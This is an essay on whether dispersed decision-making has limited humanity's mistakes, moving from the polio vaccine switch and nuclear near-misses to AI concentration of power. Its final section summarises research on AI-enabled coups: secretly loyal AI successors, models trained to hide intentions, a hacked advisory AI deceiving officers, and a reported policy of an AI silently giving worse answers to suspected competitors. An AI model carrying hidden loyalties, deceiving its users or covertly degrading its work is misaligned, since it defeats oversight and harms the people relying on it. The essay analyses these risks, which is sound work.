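The first assessments were enthusiastic. Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues called the switch a "monumental public health achievement", but they were mainly judging whether countries had stopped using the old vaccine on time.

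Blake and colleagues measured how widely vaccine virus was circulating by testing stool samples from children whose sudden paralysis had causes other than polio. The share containing type 2 vaccine virus fell from 3.9% at the time of the switch to 0.16% two months later. By August 2017, type 2 outbreaks had paralysed 36 children in four countries, 27 of them in Syria. The researchers thought the absence of wider outbreaks supported synchronized withdrawal, but they warned that health workers had to stop the remaining outbreaks before many more children grew up without immunity.

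When Roland Sutter, a co-author who worked in WHO's polio department, announced the findings, he called the switch a success but also acknowledged that outbreaks in Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Horn of Africa were proving very difficult to stop (Sutter, *Study shows “the switch” was a success*).

In September 2024 Molodecky and Sutter, both co-authors of that study, reached the opposite conclusion, writing in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* that "the switch was a failure". In the eight years after the switch, type 2 vaccine-derived polio paralysed more than 3,300 children across 43 countries, and the eradication programme spent over $1.8 billion on outbreak response. The table shows how cases rose and then partly declined.

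| Period | Children paralysed by type 2 outbreaks | Countries with cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A typical year before the switch | Fewer than 80 | Fewer than 10 |
| May 2018 to April 2019 | 84 | 7 |
| May 2019 to April 2020 | 544 | 21 |
| May 2020 to April 2021 | More than 1,000 | 24 |
| May 2021 to April 2022 | 758 | 20 |
| May 2022 to April 2023 | 601 | 20 |

Molodecky and Sutter describe this as a tenfold rise in cases. They compare the total with 318 cases in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016. That period is somewhat shorter, so the yearly rate rose about eightfold.

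The switch also prevented some harm that these figures leave out. The old vaccine directly paralysed an estimated 200 to 400 people a year, and Sutter attributes about 40% of such cases to type 2. Removing type 2 could have prevented 80 to 160 cases a year, or at most about 1,300 over eight years. The true benefit was probably smaller, because health workers kept using large amounts of type 2 vaccine against outbreaks. The rise in outbreak cases was more than twice even the largest estimate of this benefit.

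The outbreaks were hard to end because live type 2 vaccine, the best tool against them, could also start new ones. It gives better gut immunity than the injected vaccine, but if a campaign misses too many children, the vaccine virus can spread among them and evolve. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of the 26 separate vaccine-derived lineages detected after the switch came from vaccine given inside the country. Pakistan and Syria quickly ended their first outbreaks with repeated, large campaigns.

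Supplies soon ran low. Planners had wanted a stockpile of 750 million doses of live type 2 vaccine but settled for 519 million, because they expected outbreaks to become less common each year. Manufacturers had already stopped making the ingredients. When cases rose from 84 to 544 in a year, health workers used about 110 million doses, roughly the same as the year before. Many campaigns covered too small an area.

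Some governments also delayed campaigns while they waited for a new, genetically more stable type 2 vaccine, which became available in 2021. It was an improvement but not the complete solution some officials had hoped for, because by May 2024 it had given rise to at least 15 new vaccine-derived lineages, which paralysed 94 people.

Egypt's experience suggests that good routine vaccination could have prevented much of the paralysis. More than 95% of Egyptian children received their routine vaccines, and although type 2 virus circulated there for about two years, it did not paralyse anyone. But the programme made the switch with only about half the injected vaccine it needed worldwide, so countries that seemed to be at low risk had to wait. Two of them, Angola and Ghana, later had 141 and 33 cases.

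### Was synchronization to blame?

Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame vaccination campaigns that were too late, too small or poorly run, and leaders who took too long to recognize the problem and change course. They do not blame synchronization itself. Planners had not specified in advance what would count as failure, and nobody carried out a formal review in the third year, when stronger action might still have prevented the worst outbreaks. The early successes in Pakistan and Syria support this explanation. However, the eradication programme commissioned the evaluation and Sutter had helped run its research, which may have made it easier to criticize the plan's execution than the plan itself.

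Ending routine use of the live type 2 polio vaccine everywhere at the same time probably made the failure worse. More than a hundred countries needed the injected vaccine within a few years, and manufacturers could not make enough. They also had little reason to keep making the live vaccine, and strict rules on storing and handling the virus made it even harder to go back. If high-risk countries had continued using the live vaccine for longer, factories would have had to keep supplying them.

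Withdrawing the old vaccine everywhere also removed the most useful comparison. Because no similar high-risk country kept using it, nobody can say precisely how many of the extra cases the withdrawal caused. Wars, weak routine vaccination and the COVID-19 pandemic would have caused some outbreaks anyway. The countries that had already changed to injected vaccine were a poor control group because they were mostly richer and had better sanitation.

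A phased withdrawal could have caused other problems. If the safest regions had gone first, planners would have learned little from their success about Nigeria or the Congo. Countries still using the old vaccine would also have kept exporting type 2 virus, which was why planners wanted everyone to stop together. But well-vaccinated countries with good sanitation could have coped with occasional imports much better than the countries where the largest outbreaks occurred.

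Molodecky and Sutter advise the programme to consider withdrawing types 1 and 3 in phases. Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific could stop first, then South-East Asia, then the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. They also recommend defining failure in advance, reviewing progress every three months and continuing to buy outbreak vaccines for more than five years. Another failure would be more serious because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, compared with one in 2,000 for type 2.

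That withdrawal is probably still years away. Molodecky and Sutter thought in 2024 that meeting the conditions for it would probably take at least five years of maximum effort. The eradication programme has since moved its target for ending type 2 outbreaks to 2029. Type 2 outbreaks paralysed roughly 300 people in 2024 and fewer in 2025, but the programme planned to cut its budget for 2026 by about 40% because donors were giving less.

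The polio switch did limited harm to humanity as a whole, although the paralysis is permanent for most of the children who suffered it. The harm was limited mainly because type 2 polio paralyses few of the people it infects and because other vaccines remained available. Refusals by individual countries played no part in limiting it, since every country that used the oral vaccine made the switch.

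### How the world eradicated smallpox

Worldwide action against a disease can also succeed. In 1967, when WHO intensified its campaign against smallpox, the disease still infected more than ten million people a year and killed about two million. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Separate national decisions could not have eradicated smallpox. A country could eliminate the disease at home, but it remained in danger as long as people elsewhere had it. In 1972, for example, a pilgrim returning from the Middle East brought smallpox to Yugoslavia, which had not had a case since 1930, and 35 people died. Eradication required cooperation even between Cold War rivals. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide programme in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States paid for much of the work in West Africa.

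Countries shared the goal of eradicating smallpox, but they did not have to use the same methods at the same time. During an outbreak in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so he and his colleagues looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This stopped the outbreak, and health workers in other countries adopted the method. It was especially useful in India, where mass vaccination alone had not ended transmission. West Africa became free of smallpox in 1970, South America in 1971 and Asia in 1975, so later campaigns could learn from earlier ones.

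Smallpox was also an easier target than polio. Almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so health workers could find outbreaks and vaccinate the people around them. The vaccine contained a different virus that could not evolve into smallpox, so a country that continued vaccinating did not endanger a neighbour that had stopped. Each government could therefore end vaccination when it was ready. Britain stopped routine vaccination of children in 1971 and the United States in 1972, years before some other countries.

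Eradication left almost everyone born since 1980 without immunity to smallpox. Although the Soviet Union helped with eradication, it secretly produced tonnes of the virus as a weapon. Official stocks remain in one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia. An accident or attack in one country could now put people everywhere at risk. Several governments keep large stockpiles of vaccine in case this happens, and manufacturers still produce the vaccine.

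## What survival so far can and cannot show

Civilization has survived famines, plagues, two world wars and decades of leaded petrol while many separate decision-makers made choices, but this doesn't show that decentralization was the reason. Survival is only one observation, and other explanations fit it equally well. The record is also filtered, because a mistake that killed everyone would have left nobody to describe it.

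### Whether survivors can trust their own history

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this filter makes people underestimate the risk of deadly catastrophes. Their example is a volcanic eruption as large as the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%. If eruptions always killed everyone, no one would find one in their planet's past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues call this hidden region of possible histories the anthropic shadow.

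The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the conclusion leaves out the evidence from survival itself, which is more likely where eruptions are rare. Suppose people do not know whether the chance of an eruption is 50% or 10%, and they find no eruption in their past. They had a 91% chance of surviving if the lower figure is right and a 55% chance if the higher one is, so survival favours the lower figure by a factor of about 1.65. Finding no eruption adds a factor of only 1.09, because most survivors find none either way. Multiplied together, these give 1.8, the same factor people would get if they ignored selection and divided the 90% chance of no eruption by the 50% chance, so the evidence from survival exactly offsets the selection effect.

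Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. Unlike people on Earth, the Martian could have found Earth dead, but both know the same facts about its eruptions. Thomas concludes that they should make the same estimate.

A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar argument using Russian roulette with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If you pick a gun at random, pull the trigger and live, you should be very confident that you have the safer one. Someone who thought survivors learn nothing from surviving would see no harm in switching guns for the next round, but switching would almost certainly kill them.

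The dispute is not fully settled. According to the same post, the shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets and people treat themselves as random members of a group that includes only observers at the same stage of history. That choice of group seems arbitrary, so survival is probably evidence that past risks were low, but it is much weaker evidence about what kept them low.

### How much a long record can rule out

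Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the length of time humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk is constant at μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, since at that rate the chance would be only 10%. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

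Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether observer selection could undermine these bounds. In their main test, it changed the bounds by less than a factor of two. It could seriously weaken them only if early humans had practically no chance of developing science sooner than they did. Thomas thinks even this correction was unnecessary. Other evidence is consistent with the bounds. For example, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

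However, the bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and arsenals large enough to threaten civilization are younger still. The formula that gave a bound of 1 in 87,000 gives a much weaker one, about 1 in 35 per year, when applied to 81 years. If the yearly risk were 1%, humanity would have a 44% chance of surviving that long, so its survival so far is no reason to reject that figure.

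John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious bound on the risk from natural causes.

The long record of human survival is also weak evidence for the decentralization hypothesis. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments to cause extinction. That protection comes from geography, and the subjects of a world empire could be just as spread out.

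### Explanations that predict the same thing

Past mistakes may have stayed limited because many people decided separately, because technology was too weak to do worse, because people and news travelled slowly, because particular people were careful, or because humanity was lucky. Suppose each of these five explanations starts with a 20% chance of being the main reason. The table updates those chances using only the fact that humanity has survived, with invented but plausible figures for how likely survival was under each explanation.

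| Main reason | Chance of survival if true | Belief after survival | What else we should find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak technology | 96% | 24% | Danger grows with destructive power, whatever the politics |
| Slow travel and news | 92% | 23% | Harm spreads further as contact gets faster |
| Separate deciders | 92% | 23% | Mistakes that could have spread stop where somebody refuses |
| Caution by particular people | 80% | 20% | Someone prevents a disaster that others in the same job would have allowed |
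| Luck | 40% | 10% | Disasters fail to happen for reasons nobody planned |

By Bayes' rule, survival is evidence against luck, but it raises the probability of the explanation based on separate decision-makers only from 20% to 23%. It cannot distinguish that explanation from slow travel.

The last column is more useful. Suppose a harmful practice could easily have spread to a country but didn't because that country refused it. If this is 60% likely when separate deciders are the main protection and 10% likely when weak technology is the main protection, one such case multiplies the odds in favor of separate deciders by six. The American refusal of thalidomide is such a case, though civilization was never at stake.

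These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for the future. Bostrom warns in *Existential Risks* that accelerating technological progress may be bringing humanity to a critical phase. If weak technology was the main protection, people are losing that protection no matter how many governments there are.

### The submarine B-59

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test, because neither weak technology nor slow communication can explain why civilization has survived them. For decades, a few governments have been able to devastate the world, and the rest have not been able to protect themselves just by refusing to build bombs.

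On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The American navy did not know about these torpedoes. During the missile crisis it had orders to make submarines surface by dropping practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. Washington told Moscow of this, but the submarine commanders later said they never received the message. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the commanders had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if an American attack breached the hull.

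American ships closed in on one of the submarines, B-59, on 27 October. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside had reached at least 45 °C, and men were fainting. The famous version of what followed comes from *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board, recalls that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

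Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in 2012. In this version, the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American planes flew low overhead with searchlights on and fired their cannons. Savitsky took this for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. The National Security Archive (2022) reports that the order never reached the torpedo officer.

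Arkhipov's only known public statement on the incident is *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997). In it, he did not mention a nuclear torpedo or claim to have stopped anyone. He said the searchlights had blinded the captain, who could not give any orders until he saw that the planes were firing past the submarine. But Arkhipov added that a captain could have dived on instinct, and that nobody underwater would then have asked whether the shots were aimed at them.

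*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other commanders do not believe Savitsky gave the order. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59, though they had good reason to keep one quiet. Orlov himself thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate launch. American aircraft carriers had nuclear depth charges, so a Soviet torpedo would probably have brought a nuclear reply at sea. Nobody knows whether the fighting would have spread to cities.

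### The false alarm of 1983

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high tensions of autumn 1983, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Soviet satellites reported an American missile on its way, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, commanding the early-warning bunker, doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles and correctly reported a false alarm.

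Petrov prevented a nuclear war only if Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning. But the Soviet Union had organized its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The alarm also went automatically to higher headquarters, where at least three more levels of command would have assessed it. Even if all of them had believed it, the likely response was a preliminary order to ready the forces, with no launch until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov was therefore probably one safeguard among several, though he made a brave decision without knowing what would follow.

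Humanity's survival suggests that such incidents came less close to catastrophe than the most dramatic accounts imply. If the Cold War had included ten incidents that each had an even chance of ending civilization, humanity would have survived all ten only about once in a thousand times. If each had a 5% chance, humanity would have survived about 60% of the time, but a 40% chance of civilization ending is still a terrible risk to accept.

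### Who could launch and who could refuse

Dispersed authority within the Soviet navy both helped and hurt in 1962. B-59 was safer with a second senior officer on board. Orlov recalls only a consultation, although popular retellings often describe a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone refused. The officers endured the same heat, explosions and lack of news, so their errors were probably correlated. According to Ketov, it helped most that Arkhipov had stayed on the tower and could see something Savitsky had missed.

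On another submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo's security warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Burr and Blanton recount that Shumkov then told his subordinates he had no intention of using it.

But Moscow had also given four captains the physical means to start a nuclear exchange and could barely communicate with them, a situation close to the unilateralist's curse within a single navy. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and faulty equipment might more than once have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

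Governments could reduce this danger by requiring more approvals, but they hesitate because a force that needs many approvals might fail to respond to a real attack. In the United States, crew members must act together to launch a missile, but the president can order the launch alone.

### Whether more nuclear states would help

A government that acquires nuclear weapons can start a nuclear war, but it gains no power to veto another government's decision to start one. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Two nuclear states form one pair that could fight, while nine form 36. Even if the risk grew with the number of states rather than the number of pairs, and each state had a 0.1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one in 80 years would rise from 15% with two states to 51% with nine.

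The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the risk would not grow in this way, because nuclear weapons make leaders more cautious. Scott Sagan replied that military organizations make mistakes whatever their leaders want, and that new nuclear states may have weaker safeguards. The record of India and Pakistan gives some support to both views. They fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but they kept the war limited.

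Waltz may be right that nuclear weapons prevent some conventional wars. But his argument is mainly about deliberate choices, while the incidents of 1962 and 1983 involved confusion and faulty equipment. So more nuclear states would probably increase the danger to civilization.

Refusals to build or keep nuclear weapons have still helped indirectly, because each leaves one fewer government able to start a nuclear war. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and many countries that could build them have chosen not to. But refusing does not protect a country from a war that others start. Treaties, alliances and the threat of sanctions also encouraged many of these choices, so they were not fully independent.

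### How famous cases mislead

The incident on B-59 became widely known only after a 2002 conference in Havana. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Petrov's story appears in NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, in the collection *Heroes and Hiccups*.

Such stories make individual caution look more important than it may have been, because people remember a hero more easily than a routine check. If an officer made the wrong call and a lock or a superior stopped the launch, the officer had little reason to talk about it. Most known cases also come from the United States and the former Soviet Union, since other nuclear states have released much less information.

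In June 1980, faulty electronics showed American forces Soviet missiles that did not exist. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) covers these incidents, which few people remember. A Senate report that year counted about 150 significant false alarms in eighteen months, four of which raised the alert level of American forces. Anyone who studied only those four would miss how often ordinary checks worked.

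For a less biased sample, researchers would select cases without regard to outcome, such as every alarm above a set level in the logs of every nuclear state. For each alarm, they would record how many further checks remained, whether those checks used separate information, and whether a typical officer would have made the same decision. For technologies, they could include every industrial chemical that companies introduced in a given decade, even harmless ones and those that governments rejected early.

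That second list would probably contain many successful refusals that historians have overlooked, because people rarely write books about products that do little harm. Leaving these cases out makes the decentralization hypothesis look weaker than it is, but we also have no history in which rival governments destroyed civilization, which makes it look stronger.

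## Whether AI leaves fewer people in charge

Many of the refusals that limited past mistakes came from people who were supposed to obey. Merchants smuggled goods past the Ming sea bans, and an officer on the Soviet submarine B-130 told his captain that they could not arm the nuclear torpedo without permission from headquarters. Rulers and commanders had to tolerate some disobedience because they needed the people who disobeyed. If AI systems could do those people's work, one person's decision might go much further before anyone could stop it.

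### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. They consider what would happen if AI became better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could also control robots that replace soldiers and labourers.

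There could be many of these systems. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI uses computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, but even one million is comparable to the number of people in the American armed forces.

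Replacing people with copies of one system also removes separate chances to refuse. Suppose a plot needs twenty people, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing. All twenty go along only 12% of the time. If copies of one AI system do all twenty jobs and all respond alike, with the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, the plot goes ahead 90% of the time. Officers in a real coup are less independent than the people in this example, because each tries to guess what the others will do. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, and more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

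The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and could insist that military AI follow their orders. Designers might agree, reluctant to let a weapon decide which orders are lawful.

The head of an AI company who had replaced most human researchers with obedient AI systems could act less visibly, by telling those systems to build a successor that was secretly loyal to him or her. That successor could pass the loyalty on to later versions, and the company could eventually sell one to the army. Researchers have already trained models that hide their intentions, but Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Auditors may get better at detecting it, though perhaps not if the company has much stronger AI than they do.

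Plotters could also exploit everyone else's reliance on one AI system. In one scenario, most officers take strategic advice from the same AI. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells the others that a coup already has broad support, and hardly anyone resists.

Each of these scenarios requires several things to go wrong together, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. The most doubtful step is replacing soldiers, because a leader whose AI can only write, plan and hack still needs people to occupy buildings and arrest opponents.

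Governments already have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and AI could let them use those powers selectively against opponents. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, warns in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) about AI tax agents that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if the government told them to go after its enemies. This danger seems more immediate than a robot army because the AI would only have to do office work.

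### How one country could dominate the rest

The harm from a coup in one country would be limited as long as other governments stayed independent. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a country with far better AI might end that independence. Such a country could stop others from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or keep its economy growing faster than theirs.

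Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its share would reach 77% after ten years and 97% after twenty. No large country has sustained such growth, and rivals would try to copy or steal whatever made it possible. But the example shows how a country could gain, through faster growth, the kind of dominance that has usually required conquest.

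The leading developer could also use its AI to extend its lead. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, a four-month lead would amount to as much progress as now takes 40 months. Rivals would speed up too, but later, and by then the leader might have bought most of the available chips or persuaded its government to restrict the competition.

Economic dominance would not automatically give one government control over the others, because a poorer country with nuclear weapons could still threaten to retaliate. Barak worries that nuclear powers might fear losing this protection and use their weapons before defences could stop them. An attempt to dominate the world could therefore lead to catastrophe even if it failed.

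### How AI could make decisions permanent

Dictators die, and policy has often changed afterwards, as it did in China after Mao. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. Human institutions drift because each generation of officials interprets the rules differently. An AI system that understood the aims of an institution's founders could be stored as data, copied exactly and consulted again centuries later. Other AI systems could carry out its rulings.

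Digital records can last because their keepers can compare copies and repair errors. Suppose each copy of a record has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption each year. A single copy would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years intact. If there are seven copies, and every year their keepers restore any that differ from the majority, they lose the record only if at least four copies fail in the same year. The chance of that happening at any time in 10,000 years is about one in three million, provided that the copies fail independently. Independence can protect people from a ruler's mistakes, but here it could protect the ruler's instructions from change.

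Enforcing instructions is harder than preserving them, because the AI systems must follow them reliably and no outside power can be strong enough to intervene. Davidson and colleagues think that coup leaders could fully lock in their control if they dominated the whole world. If they held only one state, foreigners might stop them. However, governments might sign permanent treaties not to interfere with one another, which would let several regimes become permanent. Such a world would be less vulnerable to a single shared error than a world under one regime, but the people inside each regime would have lost foreign intervention as one of their main hopes of rescue.

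### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

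If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people need. Governments could get their revenue from AI companies instead of citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-funded states, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Competition would make the change hard to refuse. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals, and a government that relied on human officials and soldiers would fear falling behind other states. Foragers who refused to farm faced a similar problem because farming societies took their land. Having many separate companies and governments adds to this pressure, as each has to worry about what the others will do.

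AI might also remove a check that limited past errors. Harmful ideologies used to need human followers, so one that badly damaged its own society tended to disappear when that society failed in competition with others. If AI systems could spread an ideology and do the work that keeps a society running, the ideology could keep harming people long after a human society following it would have collapsed.

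Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would not necessarily restore people's power, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

The comparison with oil states is not conclusive. Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969 and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. Retired people in rich democracies also keep considerable influence without working, because they vote. Barak thinks voters would force the government to act if AI caused widespread economic pain, as long as democracy survived. These are good reasons to doubt that losing jobs would quickly lead to losing power, but they are weaker if AI also replaces the officials, police and soldiers who now have to accept an election result for it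 to take effect.

People could make fewer and fewer of the important decisions even if the world still had about 200 states and millions of firms, so counting governments and companies would not reveal this problem.

AI-optimized persuasion might replace public debate even in a divided world, as the forum commenter on MacAskill's work expected. Separate societies would then keep their own governments but lose an important way of noticing their mistakes. The commenter also doubted that someone who took over the world with AI would have worse values than the average person, because taking power this way might require more technical foresight and less ruthlessness than past dictators needed.

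The doubt about debate is serious, and nobody has good evidence about how well public argument would hold up. But it is a weak reason to prefer a single ruler, who would have the same tools of persuasion and no foreign rivals to expose their use. The commenter hopes a wise ruler would set up new ways to make moral progress, but this assumes the ruler is already wise.

### The case for fewer developers

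The unilateralist's curse is the strongest reason to want only a few developers of powerful AI. If each developer had an independent 2% chance per year of releasing a system that caused a worldwide catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 6% with three developers and 33% with twenty.

Competition can also raise the risk from each developer. A company that is two months ahead of its rivals loses its lead if it spends three months on extra tests, while a company without close rivals has time to run them. Governments can inspect three developers more thoroughly than fifty, and safety standards are easier to agree on when only a few companies have to accept them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and better protect its systems from theft.

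They still recommend against a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would know enough to check its work. It might test its AI for secret loyalties using other AI systems that have the same loyalties. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a flaw in its systems could affect both at once.

Power could change the people who ran such a project, too. Leaders who need other people's cooperation have everyday reasons to consider those people's interests, and the leaders of a dominant project would have far fewer such reasons. The position would also attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Even if the leaders were good, everyone else would depend on their goodwill and have little recourse if they changed their minds. Two or three projects of similar strength would reduce this problem because each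 could expose abuses by the others, although they might collude.

In *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak argues more broadly for dispersed power, writing that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself. Barak credits the success of the United States over 250 years to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents, and wants AI restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. For hacking, Barak expects wide access to AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because AI can fix software cheaply and give even a small hospital round-the-clock protection. Barak is less sure that defenders would benefit more in the case of biological weapons.

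Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes a similar view in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). Konwinski cites, among other examples, an Anthropic policy that allowed its AI to silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski's main objection is that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

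Konwinski argues that safety comes from error correction, which needs many people who can examine a system and challenge its makers. Aviation became safer this way, as investigators studied crashes and engineers changed later aircraft. But this method works only if people survive the mistake and can change what caused it. A developer can patch a faulty office assistant but cannot recall instructions for making a pathogen once thousands of people have copied them. The case for openness is strong for most uses of AI and much weaker for the few that could do irreversible harm.

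### How concentrated AI was in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, make the strongest publicly available AI models. According to Davidson and colleagues, as of April 2025 they were the only developers that had ever led GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. These companies keep their best models on their own servers and can withdraw access.

Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can keep running a downloaded model even if its developer later objects. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough measure of how much people outside the leading companies could do without those companies' permission. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

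Chinese companies have made some of the strongest open-weight models. In April 2026 the American government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how Moonshot, another Chinese company, narrowed the gap in July with Kimi K3. In one ranking, Kimi K3 beat a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until the previous month.

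Open-weight models still trailed closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and Barry applies the same approach to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are kept private.

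| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models were behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

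The larger gap on private tests may mean that some developers tune their models to well-known questions. If so, results on public tests make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are.

A gap of a few months matters when progress is fast. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open models, the length has been doubling every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in just under a year if both trends continued. But AI trends often change within a year, so this is only a rough estimate.

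These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Developers often use a new model internally for months before selling it, so the leaders are probably further ahead than the table shows. If the leaders begin to keep their best models for themselves, their lead could grow even while published comparisons show it shrinking.

Computing power is more concentrated than the ability to release a good model. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they recorded, and China about 15%. Companies owned 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The researchers' data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and companies have built a lot since, so the current shares could be quite different. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars, which no university can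 easily pay.

Governments have so far acted mainly as customers, regulators and funders. In the United States, a congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but the government has not merged the leading developers. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. Some countries are building their own alternatives. In Switzerland, for example, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

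In late 2026 a few companies lead, but others are close behind, and no developer has gained a lasting lead. The scenarios involving robot armies and permanent rule are still forecasts. A disadvantage of the short gap is that six or seven months after a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, anyone with enough hardware may be able to run an open model that matches it, and nobody can take that model back.

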